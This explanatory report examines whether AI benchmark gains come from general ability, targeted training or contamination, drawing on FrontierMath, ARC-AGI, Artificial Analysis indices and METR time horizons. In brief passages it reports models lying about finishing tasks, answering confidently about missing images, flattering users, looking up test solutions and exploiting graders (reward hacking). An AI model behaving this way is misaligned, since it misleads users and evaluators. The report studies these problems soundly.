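| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 95.0%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026, OpenAI's own figure) | none known |
| Humanity's Last Exam | below 10% (January 2025) | 68%, Claude Opus 5.5 (October 2026) | later score is on HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions |

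Artificial Analysis reported that by late November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Google had released Gemini 4 Neon, so newer models may have beaten these scores.

Epoch AI published the corrected FrontierMath in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of its problems. A model can't get credit for a right answer when the answer key is wrong, so the corrections explain a small part of the rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% would correspond to about 9% on the remaining problems.

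The change to Humanity's Last Exam is harder to allow for. HLE-Diamond is a cleaned subset of the original questions, with 500 that test reasoning and 500 that test knowledge. It includes 272 questions with images, whereas Artificial Analysis used to run only the 2,158 text questions in the full set. Artificial Analysis warns that the two scores are not directly comparable. On ARC-AGI-2, most of the rise came before Astra. GPT-5.5 was already at 85.0% in April 2026, according to a list of scores compiled by Mikhail Doroshenko.

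### What each explanation predicts

General ability, targeted training and contamination can each make a score rise quickly, but they predict different results on other tests.

| Explanation | Hidden questions from the same benchmark | A new test of the same skill | Unrelated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | about the same score | higher scores | higher scores |
| Targeted training | about the same score | smaller gains, especially if the format changes | little change |
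| Contamination | a much lower score | little gain | little change |

Hidden questions can reveal contamination, but they can't distinguish general ability from targeted training, because a model trained on 20,000 similar problems will do well on the hidden ones too. A new test of the same skill is more informative, although a low score may only mean that the new test is harder.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

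OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, but Epoch AI did not disclose this until December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark. Earlier models had solved less than 2% of the problems. In January 2025, Epoch AI said OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had access to them and their solutions, except for the solutions to a withheld set of about 50. OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems.

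In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public release of OpenAI's o3, which scored about 10%, lower than in OpenAI's own test the previous December. The two scores aren't directly comparable, so the drop is less suspicious than it looks. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested, Epoch AI used a larger and newer set of problems, and OpenAI may have let its model use more computing power on each problem.

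In January 2026 Epoch AI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro on the 48 non-public problems in FrontierMath Tier 4. The model solved 5 of the 28 problems whose solutions OpenAI had (18%) and 10 of the other 20 (50%). If contamination had inflated the model's score, we would expect it to have done better on the 28.

The withheld problems may have been easier. If both groups had been equally hard for the model, a gap this large in either direction would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. If the withheld problems were easier, that could hide a small benefit from access to the others. But if OpenAI had trained the model heavily on the 28 solutions, the model would probably have solved far more than five of those problems.

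By September, GPT-6 Astra was failing only about one problem in the corrected set. If that set still included a similar share of withheld problems, Astra must have solved nearly all of them, so leaked solutions can't explain its score. OpenAI could still have trained Astra specifically for this kind of problem, because it had 28 worked examples of what Epoch AI's authors considered a Tier 4 problem, which its rivals lacked.

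### Problems without known answers

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set consists of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nobody knows the answers, so a model can't have memorized them. In a September 2026 run with a fixed budget, AI solved two of the 68.

Even this protection can fail, because a problem can be listed as open after someone has solved it. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists them, replied that GPT-5 had found existing papers he didn't know about. An evaluator therefore has to search the literature as well as check the proof before counting a solution as new.

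A model with real mathematical ability could well solve nearly all of FrontierMath's Tier 4 and very few of Erdős's problems, because every Tier 4 problem had an author who knew how to solve it, whereas mathematicians have tried Erdős's problems and failed. The gap between Astra's 97.6% and 2 of 68 therefore doesn't show that the FrontierMath score was inflated, and the 66 failures are little evidence of how labs train. The two solutions are good evidence of some general ability, since neither memorization nor a known pattern of answers would have produced them.

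### New puzzles for the same skill

ARC Prize publishes practice puzzles and scores models on others that it keeps off the web. In December 2025 it described a sign that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was already familiar with the format. The model received a puzzle as a grid of numbers, with no mention of ARC or of colours, but in its reasoning it called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the colours ARC uses. ARC Prize concluded that the model's training data contained a good deal of ARC material. Google may not have included the material deliberately, because the practice puzzles are all over the web, but this exposure probably helped the model's score on the hidden puzzles.

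Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the next test in the series, give some idea of how far such gains carry over. GPT-5.5 had scored 85.0% on ARC-AGI-2, but the later GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's interactive games in the Standard harness. Astra then reached 62.7%. The initial drop would be expected if the earlier gains came from targeted training. But the games also require a model to explore and plan many moves ahead, so even a model with no special practice on grid puzzles might have done much worse. Astra's rapid improvement could equally come from better general reasoning or from practice on similar games.

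### How Epoch's index combines benchmarks

Unrelated tests should show whether a model has improved in general, but few models take all the same tests, and the tests differ in difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts them on one scale. For each model and benchmark, it assumes

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise as capability increases. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores together. It can therefore compare two models that have never been tested on the same benchmark, much as Arena can rate two models that visitors have never compared directly. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

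The formula helps explain why a benchmark can saturate so quickly. Suppose a test has a difficulty of 160 and a steepness of 0.3. A model at 150 would score about 5%, one at 160 would score 50%, and one at 170 would score about 95%. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained about 15 points a year since 2024. At that rate, the top score on this test would rise from 5% to 95% in 16 months. The top score on FrontierMath Tier 4 made a similar rise in 14 months. Steady general progress can therefore saturate a test in little more than a year, even if no lab aims at it.

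This doesn't rule out targeted training on FrontierMath, because the index estimates each test's steepness from the scores. If several labs start training for a test at once, its scores rise faster, which may just raise the fitted steepness, a. The index is better at revealing a single model that does much better on one benchmark than expected from its other results.

The ECI gives each model a single capability number. This works if one factor accounts for most of the differences between models, as Zhang and colleagues found when they gave every model the same practice. Epoch AI found that general capability was the main pattern in frontier models' scores in 2025, but a smaller pattern separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. The Claude models were relatively good at agent tasks and relatively weak at mathematics and reading images.

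A single dominant factor in benchmark scores is some evidence that the gains reflect general ability. If training for tests produced only narrow gains, scores on different benchmarks should have become less correlated as labs chose different things to train for. But scores would also stay correlated if labs prepared for many tests at once. If Lambert is right that labs work on about 50 priority tests, a lab with more money and staff can improve on all of them together, and the gains will register as capability on the index. Tests that labs have not yet had time to prepare for are a better check.

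### The October 2026 change to Artificial Analysis's index

Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October and said that private datasets made up most of the index for the first time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI, reportedly fell from fourth place to ninth. The model may have done well on public questions because Moonshot had trained it for them.

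*Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that the best model with open weights trailed the leader by 3 points under version 4.3 of the index and by 12 under version 5. This comparison counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weights model, although Moonshot had promised its weights but not yet released them. According to IT之家, the new index removed the part of the scores that came from optimising for public questions.

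The private share is about 60% of the index's weight, rather than 60% of its questions. In the methodology published by Artificial Analysis, the nine tests have these weights:

| Test | What the model does | Weight | Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | office projects with many source files | 15% | private |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | changes to open-source software | 15% | private |
| AA-Omniscience | factual questions, with a penalty for wrong guesses | 15% | mostly private |
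| CritPt (hard subset) | physics research problems | 10% | private |
| AutomationBench-AA | tasks across business apps | 5% | private |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | scientific work at the command line | 15% | published |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | other work at the command line | 10% | published |
| HLE-Diamond | expert-level questions | 10% | published |
| GDP.pdf | questions about long documents | 5% | published |

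Version 4.3 had already raised the weight of tests with private tasks or answers from 40%, according to a copy of Artificial Analysis's September announcement kept by the newsletter The Code. Version 5 therefore raised it by less than 20 percentage points.

The mix of tests also changed. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3* lists ten tests in version 4.3.2 of the index. Version 5 dropped three of them, added FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science, and revised or replaced three others. One of the dropped tests, GDPval-AA, is a set of tasks from 44 occupations that had counted for 20% of the index in June, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

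Earlier revisions of the AA Intelligence Index had also changed scores substantially. The top score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 replaced its predecessor, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie*. Kimi K3, the model before K3.1 Pro, scored 57 in July 2026 and 44 under version 4.3.2. Raschka warns in *AA Intelligence Index* that a difference in scores between versions may reflect a change in the tests rather than in the model.

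### Whether private questions explain Kimi's fall

Hidden tests don't seem to explain all of Kimi K3.1 Pro's deficit in the index, because its largest reported deficits are on tests with published questions. IT之家 reports that it scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, compared with 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. HLE-Diamond has a weight of 10%, so it accounts for about 3 of the 12 index points between the two models. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which is also public, Kimi scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra 63%, which adds more than 4 points to the gap between them in the index.

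On the private FrontierCode, however, Kimi scored 25.5%, almost the same as Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%. Opus 5.5 led that test, but IT之家 does not give the margin, so FrontierCode may still have contributed to Kimi's distance from first place. An older result also suggests that Moonshot's models don't always do badly when the questions are hidden. In July, Kimi K3 was rated 1543 on the fully private AA-Briefcase, second to Claude Fable 5 at 1574 and more than 700 points above Kimi K2.6, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026).

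Comparing the two command-line tests may reveal more about training. Kimi K3.1 Pro led every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67%, but scored barely half as much as Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science. Artificial Analysis runs both tests in the same harness, and both require the model to work in a terminal and pass automatic checks. Terminal-Bench-Science was new to the index, so labs had less reason to prepare for it.

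Targeted training would produce this pattern of a high score on the established test and a much lower one on a new, related test. But the new test also requires scientific knowledge, and Kimi's low score on HLE-Diamond suggests that the model has less of it than its rivals. A new set of ordinary command-line tasks would help show which explanation is right, because it would require the same knowledge as the established test.

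Artificial Analysis would have to compare published and withheld questions from the same test to measure the effect of privacy by itself. It could have done this with the original version of AA-Omniscience, which had 6,000 questions, 600 of them public. An unusually high score on the public questions would have been suspicious. The current version leaves out those 600, along with questions that had become too easy, and adds new ones.

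Rankings near the top also change when new models arrive, so a model can fall several places even if its score has not dropped. One day after announcing version 5, Artificial Analysis put Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon in first place.

### The limits of private tests

A test question is no longer fully private once an evaluator gives it to a company's model. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through the providers' servers, so the provider receives every question it sends. The major labs say they don't train on business customers' data by default, but outsiders can't verify that for a test. ARC Prize calls the puzzles it uses for commercial models "semi-private" because providers receive them, and it keeps a separate set for contest entries that run offline.

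Evaluators can avoid the problem by running open models on their own machines. They could not yet do this with Kimi K3.1 Pro when version 5 appeared, because Moonshot had not released the weights.

Private questions may also come from public material. FrontierCode's tasks are changes to real open-source projects, so a model with internet access might find the original change, as some did on SWE-Bench Pro. Artificial Analysis scans each attempt for signs that the model looked up the solution and scores the attempt zero if it finds any.

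Keeping test questions secret does less to prevent targeted training. Artificial Analysis publishes a small version of AA-Briefcase and a sample of AA-Omniscience, and its methodology includes the model's instructions and the grading method. Outsiders need this information to judge whether the test is reasonable, but a lab can also use it to build its own office projects with the same kinds of files and grading. If those projects resemble real office work closely enough, training on them may also help customers, but scores on the hidden questions won't show whether it does.

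Outsiders also can't check the quality of hidden tasks. OpenAI's engineers found faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified by comparing them with the issues, which anyone else could do too. Most of FrontierMath's problems were secret, so readers had to rely on Epoch AI, which had written them, to find the mistakes. Epoch AI did not publish its corrections to 42% of the problems until more than a year and a half after the benchmark's launch.

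Grading is also hard to verify when a benchmark's tasks are private, because only people with access to them can check whether a rejected piece of work deserved to pass. On AA-Briefcase, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google grade the work, including work by their own companies' models. Artificial Analysis uses three judges to reduce favouritism and always assigns a given checklist item to the same judge. On FrontierCode, the only AI judge is OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which is also on the leaderboard. The scores don't suggest favouritism, since Claude Opus 5.5 leads that test and Luna scored 25.2%.

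## What labs say and document about their training targets

A lab's staff know what went into its training data, which outsiders have to infer from scores. But labs describe their training mostly in announcements meant to sell the model, and the people who speak more freely often work on smaller open models or sell services to the labs.

### What labs disclose about their training

Lambert, who worked on the 2024 open model Tülu 3, says its team checked popular public training datasets for benchmark questions and found overlaps between UltraFeedback and the benchmark TruthfulQA, between Evol-CodeAlpaca and HumanEval, and between NuminaMath and MATH, a set of competition problems. A lab could therefore train on test questions just by using a well-known dataset. Outsiders can check for such overlaps only if the lab publishes its training data.

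Some benchmarks come with training questions that are useful in themselves. Lambert describes the training questions for MATH and GSM8K as high-quality and, for a time, crucial. He considers it rational for a lab to train on them if it doesn't use the matching benchmark to track its progress. A technical report that lists these questions among a model's training data is therefore weak evidence that the lab wanted a higher score on that benchmark.

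Experiments on a finished model can also suggest contamination. In 2025, researchers found that reinforcement learning raised Qwen models' benchmark scores even when the rewards were random. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so Lambert argues that only contamination of the base model can explain the result. That may be too strong, because the training could also have reinforced something the model already did, such as laying out its working in a way that suits the test.

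OpenAI's announcements describe the work its models should do but say little about the tasks used to train them. *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) gives GPT-5's scores on two coding benchmarks and says that OpenAI trained the model "to be a true coding collaborator". *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) says that OpenAI trained Astra to make slides, spreadsheets and documents that follow the conventions of fields such as law, finance and accounting.

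These aims closely match some of the tests in the same announcement. In Harvey LAB-AA, a model has to find the relevant facts in a set of legal documents and write a piece of work that meets every requirement in a brief. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that a serious factual error, such as an invented citation, reduces the main score for that piece to zero. AA-AnalystAgent consists of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. OpenAI says Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts.

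It is hard to tell whether OpenAI trained its model to help lawyers or to score well on the legal test, because the same companies may be interested in both. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, tried GPT-6 Astra before its release, and Harvey's head of applied research praised the model in OpenAI's September announcement. Cognition, which sells AI programming tools, created the FrontierCode test. When companies that use models also write the tests, a lab can use the same training to please a customer and raise a score.

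OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) acknowledges that reasoning models trained for high rewards may learn to lie about having completed a task, or to sound too sure of an uncertain answer. This admission is more credible because it reflects badly on the company. To test for the problem, OpenAI removed the images from questions in CharXiv, a benchmark about scientific charts. Its earlier o3 model still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. The ordinary CharXiv score would not have revealed this.

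### What expert-written tasks cost

Labs need many tasks with automatic graders, for training as well as testing. Heiner, of the benchmark maker Surge, gives a hypothetical budget for a coding benchmark. If engineers earning $500,000 a year spend 60 hours on each task, a task costs $15,000, and 1,000 tasks cost $15 million. Each year, replacing a third of the tasks as models learn to solve them adds $5 million.

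Training environments need much the same parts as test tasks, so at Heiner's price the 2,000 software environments in the Mendbench example would cost $30 million. A large AI company could afford that more easily than a university could. Building tasks automatically from public software projects is cheaper but risks faulty tests like those in SWE-bench.

Heiner's company benefits if labs decide that good tasks require expensive experts, so the estimate is best read as a vendor's argument for quality. It doesn't show what labs spend or whether they order tasks that resemble particular benchmarks. An order that named a benchmark would be much stronger evidence that a lab was targeting it than a high score would be.

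### How OpenAI's choice of benchmarks changed

OpenAI's announcements show which results it wanted readers to notice. MSPoweruser's *OpenAI's new GPT-4o model beats Gemini and Claude to set new benchmarks* reproduces the headings of the table that accompanied OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024). Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models, lists nine benchmarks from OpenAI's graphs for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's text also mentions AA-AnalystAgent and LifeVal, a test of everyday tasks.

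| Model | Benchmarks featured | Claims about efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | MMLU, GPQA, MATH, HumanEval, MGSM, DROP | 50% cheaper |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | AIME 2025, SWE-bench Verified, Aider Polyglot, MMMU, HealthBench Hard, GPQA, an internal test of office work | 50–80% fewer output tokens than o3 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Agents' Last Exam, Terminal-Bench-Science, Vals Science Index, Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, BenchCAD, FrontierCode, Harvey LAB-AA, GDPval v2, AutomationBench, LifeVal, AA-AnalystAgent | lower cost per task on at least five tests |

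Only GPQA appears in both of the first two rows, and none of the public tests from 2024 or 2025 appears in the third. The 2024 tests mostly required short answers or short programs, while the 2026 tests more often require a finished piece of work, such as a legal document or a change to a large software project.

Saturation explains some of the departures. GPT-4o had already scored 88.7% on MMLU, 90.2% on HumanEval and 90.5% on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, according to *Education level interpretation of Gpt-4o's benchmarks*, a post on OpenAI's user forum. GPT-5 scored 94.6% on AIME 2025. A new model can't improve much on such scores, so these benchmarks are poor advertising even if the skills they test still matter.

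The selection can also change within weeks. In September 2026 OpenAI reported near-perfect results for GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4, ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities. None of these is among the eleven tests in November. Terminal-Bench 4.0 is also missing, although it was far from saturated. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% on it (The Next Web, 2026), and Kimi K3.1 Pro had since reached 67%. OpenAI may have preferred tests on which it led, or it may have left Terminal-Bench 4.0 out because the overall index already includes it.

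Artificial Analysis seems to have influenced what OpenAI reported. Three weeks after Artificial Analysis released version 5 of its Intelligence Index, OpenAI featured the index and versions of three of its tests: FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench-Science and AutomationBench. That is enough time to choose graphs but short for planning and carrying out new training, so this is better evidence about how OpenAI publicizes its models than about how it trains them.

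Internal tests are still a minority. OpenAI made two of the eleven tests in November, GDPval v2 and LifeVal, and describes only GDPval v2 as internal. Its 2025 announcement of GPT-5 also included one internal test, on work in more than 40 occupations, and HealthBench, which OpenAI had written and published. Readers can't check the tasks in internal tests, as with other hidden tests.

Two announcements may report scores on slightly different versions of the same public benchmark. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, saying it had checked that those 477 worked on its own systems. GPT-5 scored 74.9%, or about 357 problems solved. Its score on the full set would have been about 71.5% if it had failed all 23 omitted problems and about 76% if it had solved them all. OpenAI disclosed the omission, but that range is wide enough to change the ranking of models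 with similar scores.

### Competition over cost per task

By November 2026 OpenAI was competing as much on the cost of results as on their quality. In Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*, the company's president, Greg Brockman, says that buyers really want to know the price per task. He had a reason to prefer that measure, since GPT-6 Astra's price per token (a unit of text) was high compared with other models'.

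Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57. Astra cost $4.00 per task on the index and Sol $1.01, compared with $6.24 for the earlier Astra. Zvi notes that in most of OpenAI's graphs, Anthropic's best scores are similar to OpenAI's, but OpenAI's models reach a given score at a much lower price.

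Cost figures also depend on the choice of test and settings. OpenAI says Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI ran Astra at its "xhigh" reasoning setting and compared it with Fable at its maximum. Zvi calls the graph of this comparison "comical" and sees no good reason to run Fable at maximum. On the Artificial Analysis index, lowering Fable to xhigh reduces its score to 62, level with Astra, so part of Fable's high cost pays for only a few extra points.

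Astra's score also covered more tasks than Fable's (all 122, against 113) because the leaderboard dropped nine on which a substitute model had taken over from Fable. If OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra's September score of 59.3% as its baseline, the new Astra scored about 64.5% and Fable about 59%. Full marks on the nine missing tasks would raise Fable only to about 62%, so the omission can't explain the whole lead.

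OpenAI also says the new Astra beat its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam and Terminal-Bench-Science at less than a third of the cost. On the Artificial Analysis index, its cost per task was only 36% lower. OpenAI had cut input and output prices by 20%, so only part of each saving came from the model being more efficient.

Labs that compete on cost have a reason to train models to finish tasks with less text. Customers benefit if a model skips unnecessary steps, but it may also learn to stop before the task is done. Every, a company that tried Astra on its own work before release, complained that the model stopped too soon when building whole programs. Training it to use less text could explain this, but a reviewer can't tell the cause from the model's behaviour.

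### What insiders and vendors say

In an online discussion, an employee of a frontier lab says that outsiders exaggerate how much labs care about benchmarks. The employee argues that labs now have hundreds of millions of users, and that an ordinary person choosing between two chatbots doesn't know or care about the scores. The employee is well placed to know what colleagues worry about, but also has a reason to play down an accusation against them.

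The argument is strongest for casual chatbot users. Companies that buy access to models for their own software may compare scores and costs, and journalists and investors see them too. In its November announcement, OpenAI addresses businesses and developers directly and supports its claims with benchmark results throughout.

Lambert agrees that benchmark scores are often not enough to decide which model to use. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, and their headline results were almost the same. He says people learned how the two models differed by using them, especially on long tasks. He treats a gap of about one point between two announcements as noise. Lambert has no frontier model to sell, but he has less direct knowledge of the largest labs than their employees do.

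Lambert estimates that labs work on about 50 priority tests, and he also thinks release-day results barely matter. These views are consistent if labs use benchmarks mainly to choose between versions of their own models. He says the most valuable quality of an internal test is its ability to detect small differences between training runs. Scores can therefore influence training even when labs aren't competing for rank.

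Surge AI's *Benchmarks are broken* claims that frontier researchers leave academic benchmarks to "Marketing and Comms" and rely on human judgement instead. Yet it also claims that teams are under pressure to optimise for the measurement rather than the ability. Both claims can be true only if marketing staff influence the people who train the models, or if different teams within a lab want different things. Surge works with labs and may have inside knowledge, but it sells human evaluation and gives no names or figures.

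Heiner, who also works at Surge, describes how that pressure might operate. At first, raising a benchmark score improves human ratings. Later the ratings level off and eventually fall, while the score keeps rising. He says that marketing, office politics and internal incentives can make it attractive to continue past that point. This is a plausible account of Goodhart's law inside a company, but he presents it as a general pattern and doesn't identify a lab where it happened.

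Labs also sometimes flatly deny training for a test, though these denials tend to be narrow. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) discusses his informal test, in which a model must write the code for a picture of a pelican on a bicycle. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI told him that the company does not "hill climb on svg art", meaning that it does not try to improve results on such drawings. Willison adds that he would catch a lab that trained for the pelican by asking for other animals on other vehicles. This would expose a model that had learned one picture, but not one trained on thousands of different animals and vehicles. The test also has little commercial value, so the denial has no bearing on how OpenAI treats SWE-bench.

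Rivalry between labs is easier to document in their release schedules than in their training. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded with an internal "code red", as Fortune (2025) reports. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December, less than a month after GPT-5.1. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters not to see it as a direct response to Google. She would have known the schedule, but she had an interest in making OpenAI appear to follow its own plan. The company could have been training GPT-5.2 already and released it sooner because of Gemini.

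### Customer demand as a rival explanation

Labs would train models to write code even without public rankings, because customers pay for it. *Introducing GPT-5* lists writing, coding and health among the most common uses of ChatGPT and says that OpenAI improved the model in all three. OpenAI also used records of when users switched models and which answers they preferred to train the program that chooses which model answers a question.

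Product faults can lead to targeted training too. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. It then wrote tests for this behaviour and trained its models on examples that would normally have led to too much agreement. In those tests, flattering replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. OpenAI was training to improve a score, but it had written the tests to address a fault in its own product, and it accepted that less flattery can reduce user satisfaction.

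Coding is a poor case for telling whether labs train to meet customer demand or to rank higher on benchmarks, because customer demand for it is strong and prominent benchmarks measure it. Code is also well suited to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A rise in a lab's SWE-bench score is therefore consistent with any of these three reasons to train for coding.

Scores on coloured-grid puzzles are more informative, since few customers need help with such puzzles. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports that OpenAI's score on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark made up of these puzzles, rose from 17.6% with GPT-5.1 to 52.9% with GPT-5.2 four weeks later, overtaking Gemini 3 Pro's 31.1%. Over the same period, OpenAI's scores on two coding benchmarks rose by only 3.7 points (SWE-bench Verified) and 4.8 points (SWE-Bench Pro).

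If OpenAI trained for the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, customer demand would hardly explain why. But better general reasoning could also have raised the score, and the same gain in ability doesn't raise scores equally on different tests. The case that OpenAI trained for the puzzles would be stronger with evidence that GPT-5.2 improved less on unfamiliar puzzles that required the same kind of reasoning.

Customer demand for writing is high, but none of the nine graphs Zvi lists for GPT-6.2 Astra is mainly about writing. OpenAI says the model's prose is more direct and has less filler. The publication Every found it "a real step back for writing", and nobody on its team who tried the model switched back to it. If Every is right, customer demand wasn't enough to make writing improve steadily.

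The missing leaderboard may not be the reason, however. Training for good prose is harder than training for working code, even if a lab badly wants it, because a program can check whether code runs but can't reliably judge an essay. Every's verdict also comes from a team of 30, and some of the users Zvi quotes like Astra's writing. At the launch, Altman said that OpenAI had more work to do on making its models pleasant to work with and would prioritize this in later releases. His statement suggests user complaints can influence training plans, although it is only a promise.

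Better evidence would come from a skill that customers want and a program can check, but that has no prominent benchmark. If labs improved it as quickly as they improve ranked skills, customer demand would be enough to explain their choices. If a benchmark suddenly became popular while customers' needs stayed the same, and labs soon added more training tasks like it, that would suggest that labs were competing for rank. Outsiders would need dated records of the training tasks to see this, and labs rarely publish them.

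Withdrawn benchmarks also allow a partial test of whether reporting scores influences training. OpenAI no longer publishes SWE-bench Verified scores, so an independent evaluator could run its later models on the problems that reviewers judged sound and compare their progress with progress on coding tests that OpenAI still promotes. If progress slowed only on SWE-bench Verified, reporting had probably influenced training. The result would still be hard to interpret, because OpenAI's models were already close to the top score and had little room to improve. Direct business evidence would avoid this problem. For the time horizon metric, a METR researcher has suggested looking for such evidence, such as sales that depend on the number or company plans that set it as a goal.

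## How task length is measured and whether it has become a target

METR, a non-profit that tests whether AI models have abilities that could become dangerous, is best known for a chart of the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed this measure because it was unclear what ordinary benchmark scores meant for real work. It is called the 50% time horizon because it is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) explains that METR chose length because AI agents seem to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with the skills needed for a single step.

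### From human times to a time horizon

The original suite had 170 tasks. Sixty-six take a person between one and 30 seconds. Another 97 come from a collection called HCAST and take from about a minute to 30 hours. The other seven are AI research tasks that take at least eight hours. Apart from the very short ones, most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a program that scores the result.

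METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools as the models, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for errors.

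The model then attempts the tasks in a harness. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first adjust the harness on a small set of practice tasks and then run the model six times on each task in the main set. They also look for runs in which the model got a high score by exploiting the grader, known as reward hacking, and rescore them.

METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

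P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability is 50%.

Suppose a model has an h of 4 hours and a β of 0.7. A one-hour task is two halvings shorter than 4 hours, so the model's chance of success is σ(0.7 × 2), or about 80%. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer, and the chance is about 20%.

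METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which for this model would be about one hour. It comes from the same curve, so it isn't an independent measurement. One of the paper's main authors points out in a note on METR's website that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at very long tasks, because the new successes flatten the whole curve.

### Common misreadings

A 4-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person four hours, though people often take it to mean that a model can work alone for that long. A model that succeeds is usually several times faster than a person. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* cites Anthropic's statement in late 2025 that Claude could work by itself for more than 30 hours, building a workplace chat program. METR's estimates were about two hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, both released that autumn.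 The figures don't conflict, because Anthropic was describing how long Claude kept working, while METR was estimating how hard a task it could finish.

A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that it has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours in METR's original estimates. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

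The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. An employee who already knows the code may need far less time. The tasks also cover only a few kinds of work, and time horizons in other domains can be very different.

### How fast the horizon has grown

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 (METR, 2026). The first five rows below come from that release, and the last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

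| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

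On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a part of the fitting procedure that keeps the curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and Opus 4.6's fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. The January figures in the table predate the correction, so those for the more recent models are probably somewhat too high.

The doubling time depends on the period and on the tasks:

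| Period | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with the original estimates for the oldest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

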